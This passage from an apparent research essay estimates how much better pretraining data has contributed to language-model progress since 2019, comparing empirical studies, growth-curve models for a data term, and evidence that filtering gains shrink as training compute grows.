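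After readers drew conclusions about data from the paper, Alex Fogelson, who co-wrote it, replied on LessWrong that it does not claim that data must account for the remaining factor, or that data explains improvements in capabilities more broadly. The paper defines efficiency gains in terms of loss, and Fogelson says the relationship between loss and performance on practical tasks is not well understood. Data could therefore account for a small share of progress measured by loss and a large share of progress measured by test scores.

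The two studies also cover different periods. The recipe-and-corpus experiment starts with GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, so it excludes the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, the largest model-side gain that Gundlach and colleagues found. A forecast for the next five years should include a gain of that size only if the forecaster expects another architecture to improve on the Transformer by as much.

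Despite these differences, the studies' estimates for models since GPT-2 are similar. In a follow-up post, *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (2026), Hans Gundlach reports that the team's results imply a model-side gain of 2.85× at small scale between 2019 and 2023, or 1.30× a year. That rate is close to the 1.24× in the recipe-and-corpus experiment.

In these studies, the combined gain was also smaller than the product of the separate gains. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied their separate estimates for the changes from an LSTM to a modern Transformer and got 21.7×, but the measured gain from all the changes together was 7.9×. They suggest that components work best with others from the same era, so an old component does worse in a modern model than it did in its original setting. In orders of magnitude, the combined gain was 67% of the product, compared with 71% in the recipe-and-corpus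 experiment.

### A larger estimate for models

Results from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, suggest that better recipes may be worth considerably more than 3.7×. Contestants try to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible, using the same eight chips and the same web corpus. According to METR (2026), 36 contributors reduced the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes between May 2024 and March 2026, a 31-fold speedup. None of that speedup came from better training text, because the corpus stayed the same.

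Most of the speedup came from adopting existing research. METR classified the 77 records by where their main idea came from and found that techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries gave a 6.7× speedup, adapted techniques 3.0× and new inventions 1.6×. The first entry resembled GPT-2's 2019 recipe, so *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* treats the total speedup of about 30× as seven years of progress, or roughly 1.6× a year. Nearly all of the speedup came from using fewer operations rather than running the chips more efficiently.

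If a recipe gain of 31× replaced the 3.7× in the recipe-and-corpus experiment, data's share of the summed gains would drop from 65% to 42%. That share is probably too low for general training, because speedrun contestants tune everything for one model size and one target, and the competition's founder has said that some of their tricks are unlikely to work in larger models. But the contestants also produced Muon, which developers later used in large models such as Kimi K2. The recipe-and-corpus researchers don't list Muon among their improvements, so their 3.7× is probably too low for the best recipes now available.

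Gundlach also questions how much of the progress came from better data. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, matched the smallest GPT-2 model's score on HellaSwag with about a tenth of the tokens by training on FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages. For the largest GPT-2 model, he needed a quarter to a third of the tokens. But OpenAI probably trained GPT-2 on the same text many times and used a poor balance of parameters and tokens. Gundlach guesses that better text alone gave a 2–4× gain, and that better text and better use of it together gave about 10×.

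Combining that 10× with the speedrun's 30× gives a total of about 300×. Measured in orders of magnitude, data in the broad sense accounts for 40% of that total, and quality alone, at 2–4×, accounts for 12% to 24%. Gundlach warns that these estimates are very uncertain, and OpenAI published few details of GPT-2's training. The recipe-and-corpus experiment deserves more weight because it balanced parameters and tokens for every combination and needed little repetition of data. Changing the corpus still produced a 12-fold gain.

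### The cost of matching GPT-2

Karpathy later built nanochat, a small open-source language model with its training software. According to Karpathy, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. In January 2026 Karpathy could train a model that scored higher on CORE, a combination of 22 tests, for about $73, a roughly 600-fold drop in seven years.

Steven Byrnes, who wrote *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suggested how this could break down:

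- 6× from cheaper hardware
- 5× from better learning algorithms
- 2.5× from optimizations that make better use of the hardware
- 8× from better data

This split is a guess and is easy to dispute. Byrnes chose plausible numbers that multiply to 600, did not test them in detail and claims no expertise in training language models. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* estimates that hardware prices fell by about 10× between 2019 and 2024 alone, which would leave only 60× for all the software improvements, rather than Byrnes's 100×.

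If we take Byrnes's numbers as they are, data accounts for 45% of the software gain, measured in orders of magnitude. The share rises to 56% if we exclude the hardware-specific optimizations, which lower the cost of each operation but not the number of operations.

A later change to nanochat gives a more direct but much narrower measurement. In March 2026 a contributor switched the training text to ClimbMix, a corpus from NVIDIA, and the time needed to match GPT-2 fell from 2.76 hours to 2.02. Choosing a better corpus made training about 1.4× faster, even after years of work on public corpora.

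### A defensible range

A reasonable estimate is that data contributed 40% to 70% of pretraining progress since 2019, counted in orders of magnitude and measured by tests of general knowledge and reasoning. The recipe-and-corpus experiment supports the upper part of this range, while larger estimates of the gains from recipes support the lower part.

| Estimate | Measure | Data | Other software | Data share in OOMs |
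|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe-and-corpus experiment, 2019–2025 | Test scores | 12× | 3.7× | 65%; 52–92% of the joint gain |
| Byrnes's guess in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, 2019–2026 | Test scores | 8× | 5×, or 12.5× with optimizations | 56% or 45% |
| *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, 2019–2026 | Test scores for data, loss for recipes | About 10×, including better use of data | About 30× | About 40% |
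| Gundlach and colleagues, 2012–2023, revised | Loss on fixed text | Up to 6.5×, if data explains the whole remainder | 3,360× | Up to 19% |

The range would be lower if progress were measured by loss on fixed text, or if the period included the switch to Transformers. It could be higher for specialized tests. Gundlach is skeptical that most progress in general comes from data, but finds the idea more plausible for tests such as FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, because developers can produce training text aimed at such subjects.

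The largest unknown is how data's contribution to progress changes with model size. The only experiment that varied both recipes and corpora used tiny models, and the paper suggests that careful text selection may matter less in large ones. None of the estimates properly covers post-training, where AI companies now spend heavily on expert-written problems and simulated tasks.

If the range holds for frontier models, much of the software growth in current forecasts depends on data. Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated from test scores that software improves about 6× a year. With a data share of 40%, data would contribute 2.0× a year and everything else 2.9×. With a share of 70%, data would contribute 3.5× and everything else 1.7×.

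## What would a bounded data term look like, and could past data reveal it?

Better training data is estimated to have contributed a gain of 2.0× to 3.5× a year in the past, but a forecaster also needs to know whether that gain will keep compounding, slow down or stop. At least four growth curves are plausible, and all four can fit the same six years of history but differ by more than a factor of ten six years later.

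### Four shapes for the data term

Let m(t) be the gain in OOMs from better data after t years, so the compute multiplier is 10^m(t). A forecaster adds m(t) to the OOMs from training compute and other software. The sum is somewhat too high if gains from text and recipes overlap, as they did in the recipe-and-corpus experiment.

A steady exponential term is a straight line:

m(t) = gt

The experiment's 12-fold gain from data over six years is 1.08 OOMs, so g is 0.18 OOMs a year, or a factor of 1.51.

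A saturating term bends toward a ceiling of L OOMs:

m(t) = L(1 − e^(−kt))

The slope starts at kL OOMs a year and then falls, because each year's gain is the same fraction of the remaining distance to the ceiling. The simplified version of *GATE*'s rule, which holds unlimited growth constant, gives this curve for all software combined. In the full model, gains also become harder to find as software improves.

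Growth can also slow without any ceiling. In the theory that economists call semi-endogenous growth, ideas get harder to find, so steady progress requires ever more research. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, survey ways to estimate the theory's main equation, which the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995. For data, with M as the compute multiplier and I as research effort, it becomes:

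growth rate of M = θ × M^(−φ) × I^λ

The constant θ sets the overall pace. A higher φ means that each gain makes the next one harder to find. If λ is below 1, doubling the effort at any moment less than doubles the rate of progress, for example because researchers duplicate one another's work. Starting from M = 1, the solution is:

M^φ = 1 + φθ × (the running total of I^λ)

When λ is 1, the running total is cumulative research effort, and once that total is large, M rises as a fixed power of it. M has no maximum, but it grows exponentially only while effort does. If effort grows at a constant rate, M eventually grows r times as fast, where r = λ/φ.

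In the American economy, r seems to be low. Erdil and colleagues report that research input grew 5.15% a year between 1948 and 2014, while productivity grew only 1.41%. The value seems to be higher for software, and *GATE* uses 1.25, taken from their estimates. At that value, data could keep improving 1.51× a year as long as the effort devoted to it grew 39% a year.

The last shape adds up several saturating terms, one for each source of better data:

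m(t) = sum of Lᵢ(1 − e^(−kᵢ(t − sᵢ)))

Source i starts contributing in year sᵢ and has its own ceiling and speed. The sources might include web page filtering, text written by AI models, and problems written by paid experts.

Suppose each source can contribute at most 4.2×, k is 0.5, and developers open up a new source every three years. The total gain is then 3.0× after three years, 12× after six, 49× after nine and 206× after twelve. This is close to exponential growth, even though the gain from each source saturates. If developers found no new sources from year six on, the total would never pass 18×.

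*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a related pattern in algorithms. If a program uses 50% of a chip's capacity, engineers can at most double its efficiency. AI tools that speed up such work would therefore produce a temporary "growth spurt", which ends as the program nears its limit. Other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may have much further to go. A forecaster who sees only total progress can't tell how much of it comes from algorithms that are near their limits.

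### What sets a ceiling on data quality?

The idea of a ceiling has some support in the scaling law of Subramanyam and colleagues, who added their quality score, Q, to the Chinchilla equation:

L(N, D, Q) = E + A/N^α + B/(D^β × Q^γ)

Here L(N, D, Q) is the loss, not the ceiling. Q can't exceed 1, and at Q = 1 the equation is the same as Chinchilla's. The exponent γ measures how strongly the loss responds to quality.

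The last term equals B/(D × Q^(γ/β))^β. A corpus of D tokens with quality Q therefore has the same effect as D × Q^(γ/β) clean tokens.

To convert effective tokens into a compute multiplier, suppose each token in a better corpus is worth q ordinary ones. A model with N parameters and D better tokens then has the same predicted loss as one with N parameters and qD ordinary tokens. Training the second model takes 6NqD operations, q times as many as the first. The same ratio holds for every run on the better corpus, including the best run at any compute budget, so the compute multiplier is q at every scale.

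In their language-modeling experiment, Subramanyam and colleagues estimated γ = 0.401 and β = 0.396, so γ/β is about 1.01. Raising Q from 0.5 to 1 is therefore worth about 2× (2^1.01). For translation, the exponents were 0.173 and 0.250, so the same improvement is worth only 1.6×.

γ describes the effect of data quality on the loss, while the effect on tokens depends on γ/β, which for language modeling is almost exactly 1. Halving the quality was therefore equivalent to losing about half the tokens, as if the damaged half of the corpus had contributed nothing to training. This conflicts with the researchers' interpretation of a γ below 1 as a sign that models tolerate noise well, with effective data falling more slowly than quality.

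The equation also gives a reason data gains might follow a saturating curve. Subramanyam and colleagues define quality as Q = e^(−Δ), where Δ is the corpus's "deficiency", a combined measure of flaws such as noise, repetition and poor coverage of subjects. If curators remove the same fraction of the remaining deficiency each year, an initial deficiency of Δ₀ falls to Δ₀e^(−kt) after t years. The logarithm of the multiplier is then proportional to Δ₀(1 − e^(−kt)), which is the saturating form. Its ceiling is the gain from removing all of the deficiency.

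However, this ceiling depends on a fixed idea of clean data. Subramanyam and colleagues assigned a quality of 1 to their starting corpora. For language modeling this was C4, which is ordinary web text with some cleaning. A corpus better than C4 would need a score above 1, which the definition doesn't allow. They advise practitioners to choose a small, trusted set of text and treat its quality as about 1. If someone later produces text that is four times as useful per token and makes it the new reference, the ceiling rises fourfold.

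The noise in the experiments was also artificial. To lower the quality of the language-modeling corpus to 0.5, the researchers replaced half of the tokens in half of the samples with random ones. For translation, they blanked out tokens instead. Real web pages have other faults, such as being dull, wrong or mostly advertising. The researchers tested no quality below 0.5. They also used only one model size for each task, so they did not test whether quality matters equally to small and large models.

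A gain of 12× is far outside the tested range. With the language-modeling exponents, it would require quality to rise from about 0.09 to 1. OpenWebText, the 2019 corpus, consists of pages that Reddit users had upvoted, and it is hard to believe that over 90% of it was noise. Much of the gain probably came from something other than removing noise, such as choosing text closer to the test questions. The quality equation therefore makes a limit on gains from cleaning plausible, but it is little help in estimating how high the limit for all data improvements might be.

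### Fitting both curves to the same six years

If the ceiling is 2 OOMs, or 100×, a saturating term that reaches 12× after six years must have a k of about 0.13. Its growth slows from 1.81× a year at the start to 1.31× a year by year six, while the steady term grows 1.51× every year.

Despite this slowdown, the two curves stay close together over the six years. The gap is roughly at its widest at year three, when the saturating term has reached 4.4× and the steady term 3.5×, a factor of about 1.3. By year twelve, the steady term predicts 144× and the saturating term 38×.

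The other two shapes also fit the same history. For diminishing returns, suppose effort grows 39% a year until year six and then stays flat. Different pairs of λ and φ that give an r of 1.25 produce identical results while effort grows steadily, but different forecasts once it stops growing. With λ = 1 and φ = 0.8, the gain at year twelve is 47×. With *GATE*'s exponents, λ = 0.4 and φ = 0.32, it is 75×.

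| Data term | Year 3 | Year 6 | Year 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady exponential | 3.5× | 12× | 144× |
| Saturating, ceiling of 100× | 4.4× | 12× | 38× |
| Diminishing returns, effort keeps growing 39% a year | 3.5× | 12× | 144× |
| Diminishing returns, effort flat after year 6 | 3.5× | 12× | 47× or 75× |
| Successive ceilings, new source every three years | 3.0× | 12× | 206× |
| Successive ceilings, no new source from year 6 | 3.0× | 12× | 17× |

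A lower ceiling would be easier to detect. If the ceiling were 16×, a little above the 12× already reached, the saturating term would be 1.9× above the steady one at year three. With a ceiling of 10,000×, the gap at year three would be only 1.1×, yet the two forecasts for year twelve would still differ by a factor of two. Six years of data could therefore rule out a ceiling just above the current level, but not a higher one that would still affect a forecast.

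Waiting another year helps little. With a ceiling of 100×, the curves differ by a factor of 1.2 at year seven, but not by a factor of two until the middle of year ten.

### The noise in existing estimates

The measurements in the recipe-and-corpus experiment are too imprecise to detect a gap of 1.3×. The one-standard-deviation range for its six-year data gain is about 9× to 15×. Its results also don't rise consistently from year to year, since The Pile did worse than the older OpenWebText. A curve fitted to these results depends heavily on which corpus the researchers chose for each year.

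Estimates of total software progress are noisier still. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), examines models released from 2023 to 2025. For each of several levels of ability, it fits a line through the models that set a new low for the compute needed to reach that level. The median slope implies progress of 16× a year and a weighted average of the slopes implies 60×, so two reasonable summaries of the same data differ by almost a factor of four. MIRI expects progress of 20× in the following year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

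Such fits can also give absurd answers when they rest on a few models. Epoch AI's February essay gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If software improved fivefold every month, it would improve about 244 million-fold (5¹²) in a year. The same essay reports that new data widened the 95% interval for the 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues to between 1.5× and 64× a year.

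By comparison, a saturating data term would slow progress modestly. If data followed the curve with a 100× ceiling and other software improved 1.24× a year, total progress would slow over six years from about 2.2× a year to 1.6× a year. Both rates are within that interval.

Ho and colleagues had too few models to test for a gradual slowdown. When they fitted their equation only to the non-Transformer models, roughly half the sample, the central estimate of the doubling time barely changed, at 8.8 months, but the 95% interval ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months. A negative doubling time would mean that software was getting worse, so this half of the sample is too small to establish that software improved at all, let alone whether the improvement was steady or gradually slowed.

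Growth in the size of training runs makes it harder to tell whether data gains are leveling off, because some improvements help more at larger scale. Cunningham and colleagues summarize the results of Gundlach and colleagues as progress of 1.5× a year for small models and 2.5× at the frontier. Total software progress could look steady even while data gains level off, if developers get more out of scale-dependent improvements by building larger models.

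### When better software goes with larger datasets

More observations would reduce random error, but they would not fix a bias that affects most estimates based on past models. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, explains that Ho and colleagues' equation can mislead because it assumes all developers have equally good software. Companies choose how much compute and data to use based partly on how good their software is.

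Suppose developers with better software also train on more tokens. Their models improve for both reasons, but the equation includes only the tokens, so some of the improvement from software gets attributed to dataset size, and the estimate of software progress is too low. The estimate is too high if a company with excellent software decides that it can lead the market without a huge dataset. Whitfill considers both patterns plausible and does not know which is more common.

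Ho and colleagues' estimate that effective data grows 2.46× a year may be too high. They divided by a token exponent of about 0.04, while Whitfill cites controlled experiments that put the exponent around 0.37. Those experiments kept the algorithms fixed, so differences in software could not distort the results. Dividing by 0.37 would reduce the logarithmic growth rate about ninefold, so effective data would grow only 1.10× a year. With the Chinchilla constant of 0.28 given earlier, the reduction would be sevenfold.

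Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument because the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the scale of the models in their dataset. Simply dividing published rates by nine would be a mistake.

Whitfill also ran a simulation using the dataset sizes and release dates from the original study, with the true rate of progress set at 45% a year. The standard method estimated 16.5% a year when the correlation between software quality and dataset size was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The exact figures depend on how much software quality varies between developers, which Whitfill had to assume.

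This kind of bias could also distort the apparent shape of progress. If the developers with the best software once used relatively small datasets and later used the largest ones, the estimated rate would fall over time even if true progress were steady. The reverse change could hide a real slowdown.

### Measurements that could separate the shapes

The most direct test would be to repeat the corpus experiment, this time to measure the shape of the curve. Researchers would train one fixed recipe on the best corpus from each year, with several runs per corpus, and compare the gain in the first three years with the gain in the next three. A steady term gives 3.5× in both periods, while the saturating term with a 100× ceiling gives 4.4× and then 2.7×. Researchers would need to measure each multiplier to within about 10% to distinguish the two with reasonable confidence. They would also need several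 candidate corpora for each year, so that one unusual corpus could not distort the result.

This design avoids the problem Whitfill describes because the experimenters would assign the corpora and the compute. Whitfill recommends either running such experiments or finding an outside event that changed how much compute developers used without changing the quality of their software.

The experiment should cover several budgets. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish estimates of algorithmic efficiency at more than one scale, because existing figures can't distinguish gains due to better software from those due to larger runs. Measuring the effect of data at several scales would show whether the multiplier is the same at every scale, as the quality equation assumes.

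To distinguish a ceiling from diminishing returns, we need to know how much was spent on data as well as how much progress followed. A large increase in data spending should speed progress up again if returns are diminishing, but should achieve little near a ceiling. Cunningham and colleagues found hardly any estimates of what AI companies spend on data. They suggest that the companies publish totals, or that researchers combine partial figures from suppliers such as Surge AI and Scale AI.

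Spending figures will be most useful if spending has been uneven. Erdil and colleagues show that when effort and results both grow exponentially, a statistical fit can recover the ratio r but not λ and φ separately. The table above shows how much the separate values matter once effort stops growing. In the American productivity data, research and productivity rose together so closely that 67 yearly observations carried about as much information on the separate exponents as three independent ones.

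Their best results came from Stockfish, a chess program whose developers publish how many tests they run each day. The number of tests rose and fell enough for the researchers to estimate both exponents, giving an r of 0.83. Dividing the growth in efficiency by the growth in testing would have given 2.4, almost three times as much. A similar record for data, with daily or monthly spending and regular measurements of corpus quality, would be far more informative than another yearly average.

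Stockfish's efficiency also jumped in 2020, when its developers began using a small neural network to evaluate positions. A new source of training data could cause a similar jump, which a curve fitted to the older sources would not predict. To detect successive ceilings, researchers would need to measure each source separately. They would add filtered web pages, AI-written text and expert-written problems to the same base corpus one at a time, and repeat the test each year. The total gain could grow steadily even while the gain from every existing source shrank, but only if developers kept finding new sources.

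## Do gains from curating existing text shrink as models grow?

Gains from curation probably shrink as models grow, although nobody has measured how fast. The curves in the previous section depend only on time, so a corpus that gives a 12× gain at 10¹⁹ FLOP would give the same gain at 10²⁶. But filtering discards most of the available text, and larger training runs need more text. A developer who keeps a strict filter must eventually train on the same pages many times, and the model learns less from each repeat. Low-quality text also seems to do less harm to larger models, which weakens the reason for removing it.

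### How a strict filter runs short of text

Many open corpora are built from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The DataComp-LM project extracted 240 trillion tokens of text from it and filtered them to about 3.8 trillion, which make up the DCLM-Baseline corpus. The table shows how many passes a training run would need over the unfiltered text and over DCLM-Baseline at Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter.

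| Training compute | Tokens needed | Passes over DCLM-Baseline | Passes over the unfiltered pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.8 trillion | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 41 trillion | 11 | 0.2 |
| 10²⁹ FLOP | 580 trillion | 150 | 2.4 |
| 10³⁰ FLOP | 1,800 trillion | 480 | 7.6 |

Developers often use more tokens per parameter than this, because smaller models are cheaper to run, and then they need even more passes.

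Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, measured how much the repeats are worth. They trained more than 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters, for as many as 1,500 passes over the same text. They then calculated how many fresh tokens would have had the same effect:

D_fresh = U × (1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is a constant estimated at about 15. Four passes over the same text are worth 3.7U fresh tokens, so the first few repeats are nearly as useful as new text. Sixteen passes are worth only 10.5U, and no number of passes is worth more than 16U. The formula has the same shape as a saturating data term, with repeats in place of years.

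By this formula, the 11 passes over DCLM-Baseline at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP are as useful as one pass over about 8 times as much fresh text, a modest loss. The 150 passes at 10²⁹ FLOP are as useful as one pass over only 16 times as much.

The best filter therefore depends on how long the developer trains. Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, showed this for models that learn to match images with captions. They compared a pool of 128 million image-caption pairs with the 10% that a popular filter kept. The filtered pairs gave much better results when training covered 128 million examples. Beyond about 450 million, when the model had seen each filtered pair about 35 times, the unfiltered pool gave better results. The exact crossover may not carry over to language models, because this kind of training compares each pair with many others, so a larger pool may stay useful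 for disproportionately longer.

### When unfiltered text wins

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) looked for the same crossover in language models. They trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters on random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from the 240-trillion-token pool. On the smallest sample, they compared the unfiltered text with five filtered versions.

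| Filter | What it keeps | Share of tokens kept |
|---|---|---|
| Stop words | Documents with at least two very common English words, such as "the" | 50.4% |
| Repetition | Documents without too many repeated lines, paragraphs or phrases | 45.3% |
| English | Documents that a classifier scores as English | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb | Documents that pass all of the above and several similar rules | 13% |
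| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb text after deduplication and a quality classifier | 2.1% |

The researchers wanted the best result each version could give, regardless of how much compute it took, so they varied the length of training widely and tuned weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small and limits memorization. They measured the average loss on three other corpora: C4, FineWeb-Edu and a set of AI-written texts.

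The smallest model did worse when trained on unfiltered text than on text from any of the four looser filters, and longer training did not seem likely to change that. For models with 330 million parameters or more, unfiltered text gave worse results at first but eventually better results than all five filters, and this happened earlier in larger models. Results on three question-answering tests were noisier but showed roughly the same trends.

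DCLM-Baseline kept only about 14 million tokens of this sample, so it might have done worse because it had too little text. The researchers increased its share to 100 million tokens, more than RefinedWeb had, and the unfiltered text still did better. But 100 million tokens was less than a sixth of the unfiltered sample, so a shortage of text could still partly explain the result.

Another reason may be that large models can learn from bad text without losing what they learn from good text. Mohri and colleagues added documents with randomly shuffled words to the training data. The smallest model got worse, but after enough training the 330-million-parameter model did better with most amounts of shuffled text than without it. They suggest that the model still learned which words tend to appear together. Strings of random letters did not help in the same way, but they did less harm to larger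 models.

False statements could do more damage than noise, because a model cannot easily distinguish them from true ones. The researchers used an AI model to check web documents related to exam questions in four subjects, including astronomy and medical genetics. Documents that supported the correct answer outnumbered those that contradicted it by more than ten to one. The researchers describe this check as very brief, and it covered only subjects with distinctive keywords.

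### The extrapolation to 10³⁰ FLOP

To estimate the crossover for the whole pool, Mohri and colleagues compared unfiltered text with RefinedWeb at several sample sizes. For each model and sample, the crossover was the shortest training run on unfiltered text that beat the model's best result on RefinedWeb. The 1-billion-parameter model needed about one pass over the 670-million-token sample, three over the 2-billion-token sample and ten over the 10-billion-token sample. A sample 15 times larger therefore required about 150 times as much training. Larger models needed fewer passes, while the 80-million-parameter model had no crossover on the largest sample.

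A developer could reach the crossover with a huge model and a few passes over the pool or with a smaller model and many passes, so the researchers fixed the balance in two ways. One calculation assumes 600 training tokens per parameter, following the open model DeepSeek V4, and the other assumes four passes. For each, they plotted the compute needed at the crossover against pool size on logarithmic scales, fitted a straight line, and extended it to 240 trillion tokens. The estimate is about 10³⁰ FLOP in both cases.

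The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two calculations describe very different training runs. At 10³⁰ FLOP, 600 tokens per parameter means a model with about 17 trillion parameters and 42 passes over the pool, while four passes mean a model with about 170 trillion parameters. The extrapolation also spans more than nine orders of magnitude in compute, from the 1-billion-parameter model's crossover on the largest sample, at roughly 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, to the projected crossover.

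Mohri and colleagues put the largest current pretraining runs at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and cite a forecast of 10²⁹ for 2030. Their crossover is 2,000 times the current figure and ten times the forecast. If training compute keeps growing 5× a year, it will reach the crossover in about 4.7 years.

The projection covers only RefinedWeb, so another filter, perhaps one not yet invented, might still help at 10³⁰ FLOP. The experiments also covered only pretraining, and later training stages might depend on cleaner text. All the models were dense, meaning they use every parameter for every token.

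Many recent large models instead use a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (Jha, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that repetition harms these models sooner. In the smallest models tested, performance began to suffer at about four passes, compared with eight for dense models. One pass over unfiltered text worked better than 32 passes over DCLM-Baseline, and the researchers think a filter of intermediate strictness would probably beat both. These results suggest an earlier crossover for mixture-of-experts models. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a model during training, greatly reduced the harm from repetition, so developers could use it to delay the crossover.

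### Filtering at larger budgets

Below the crossover, strict filtering can improve a model even when it means repeating the remaining text many times. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) compared ten passes over DCLM-Baseline text with one pass over a RefinedWeb corpus ten times as large. DCLM-Baseline, which is more strictly filtered, gave better test scores for models with up to 12.6 billion parameters (about 1.9 × 10²² FLOP of training compute), as long as the researchers raised weight decay to suit the repetition.

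Ten passes over DCLM-Baseline would provide enough tokens for a run of about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP at Chinchilla's ratio. If the result holds at that scale, strict filtering could still be worthwhile near today's frontier. Fang and colleagues expect the result to fail once data is much scarcer than compute, when a few passes over RefinedWeb would probably work better.

Developers can also loosen a filter gradually instead of dropping it. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a study by Apple researchers, gives the best evidence on how the ideal strictness changes. They ranked web documents by their similarity to practice questions for standard tests. They then trained more than 500 models, mostly with between 10¹⁹ and 10²² FLOP, and found that keeping the top 10% of text gave a compute multiplier of 4.7× over no filtering.

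In tests of stricter and looser filters on one collection of web text, the best share to keep rose from 3% at 10²⁰ FLOP to a projected 30% at 10²³ FLOP. The models saw each document only once, so repetition can't explain the change. The researchers suggest that larger models can learn from noisier but more varied text. The best share rose much more slowly when they kept the model at 6.6 billion parameters and only trained it for longer. A developer who trains a relatively small model on a lot of text may therefore want to keep a strict filter even as its compute budget grows.

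The researchers fitted a formula for the best share of the text to keep in each of two collections. Extended far beyond the data, the formulas reach 100% at about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for one collection and 1.4 × 10³⁰ for the other. These estimates differ by more than four orders of magnitude, and the researchers warn that another type of curve might fit better near 100%. Both collections had also already been lightly filtered, so keeping all of either one is not the same as using raw Common Crawl.

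Researchers disagree about whether larger models can make good use of repeated text. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters and found that R* falls as models grow and as the number of tokens per parameter rises. At 20 tokens per parameter, their formula gives an R* of about 4 for a 600-million-parameter model. Extrapolated to 70 billion parameters, it gives 0.6, which means that even endless repetition would be worth less than one additional pass over fresh text.

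*Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) found a mild trend in the opposite direction. The researchers repeated high-quality text on mathematics, code, medicine or Wikipedia topics and filled the rest of each training run with fresh web pages, which probably limited memorization. The best number of passes over the high-quality text rose slightly with model size and was around five for mathematics. But in these experiments the supply of high-quality text grew in proportion to the training run. If the real supply is fixed and five passes remain the best choice, that text will make up a shrinking share of training as runs grow.

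Better training methods could also get more out of filtered text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) used both stronger limits on memorization and ensembles of separately trained models. They estimate that this combination matches their baseline's loss with 5.17 times less data. These methods should also help models trained on unfiltered text, so they would not necessarily move the crossover much.

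### Could better data steepen the curve?

Better data could also become more valuable with scale. If avoidable loss falls as C^(−α), a corpus that raises α by 5% has a compute multiplier that grows by 0.05 orders of magnitude for each order of magnitude of compute. Over 11 orders of magnitude of compute, the multiplier would grow by a factor of 3.5.

Some evidence shows that the choice of text can change the exponent. Goyal and colleagues cite earlier work in which the error of image-caption models fell faster with more training on OpenAI's filtered dataset than on a public one. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), researchers removed a subject from the training text. The exponent for that subject fell, so the filtered models dropped further behind on it as compute grew. But the removed text was useful for learning the subject, so this result doesn't show that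 removing junk raises the exponent.

Stricter filtering did not steepen the scaling curve in a direct comparison of two web corpora. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) compares the same models trained on FineWeb and on FineWeb-Edu, its more strictly filtered educational subset. The scaling exponent for a standard design was 0.1113 on FineWeb and 0.1095 on FineWeb-Edu. The difference is small, and each exponent depends on a separate estimate of the lowest possible loss for that corpus. FineWeb-Edu did have an advantage on tests, and models trained on FineWeb are projected to need about 1.5–1.6× as much compute as models trained on FineWeb-Edu to match GPT-3's scores.

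### A data term that depends on compute

If filtering gains shrink with scale, the data term should depend on training compute as well as time. Suppose, purely as an assumption, that filtering is worth 10× at 10¹⁹ FLOP and 1× at 10³⁰, and that the gain falls evenly on a logarithmic scale in between:

m(C) = (30 − log₁₀ C) / 11 OOMs

Each OOM of added compute then removes 1/11, or about 0.09, of an OOM from the filtering gain.

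| Training compute | Assumed gain from filtering |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ FLOP | 10× |
| 10²² FLOP | 5.3× |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 2.0× |
| 10²⁹ FLOP | 1.2× |
| 10³⁰ FLOP | 1× |

Mohri and colleagues estimated where one filter's advantage ends, but didn't estimate how it declines before that point. Most of the decline could happen near the crossover, in which case filtering would still be worth much more than 2× today. We can't tell from the Apple researchers' 4.7× figure, because it is an average over a range of scales.

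Under this assumption, a forecaster who applies a 10× gain from a small experiment to a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP overstates the gain fivefold, or by 0.7 OOMs. Applying the 12× data gain from the recipe-and-corpus experiment to a run that large could also overstate the gain, although that experiment's baseline was an early filtered corpus, not raw web text.

The effect on future growth is smaller. If training compute grows 5× a year, the gain from filtering shrinks by about 0.06 OOMs a year, so compute and filtering together grow 4.3× a year instead of 5×. The total loss is also limited, because developers can always stop filtering. At 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the remaining gain is only a factor of two, so they can lose no more than that. Newly written text need not lose value in the same way, because it adds to the supply of tokens.

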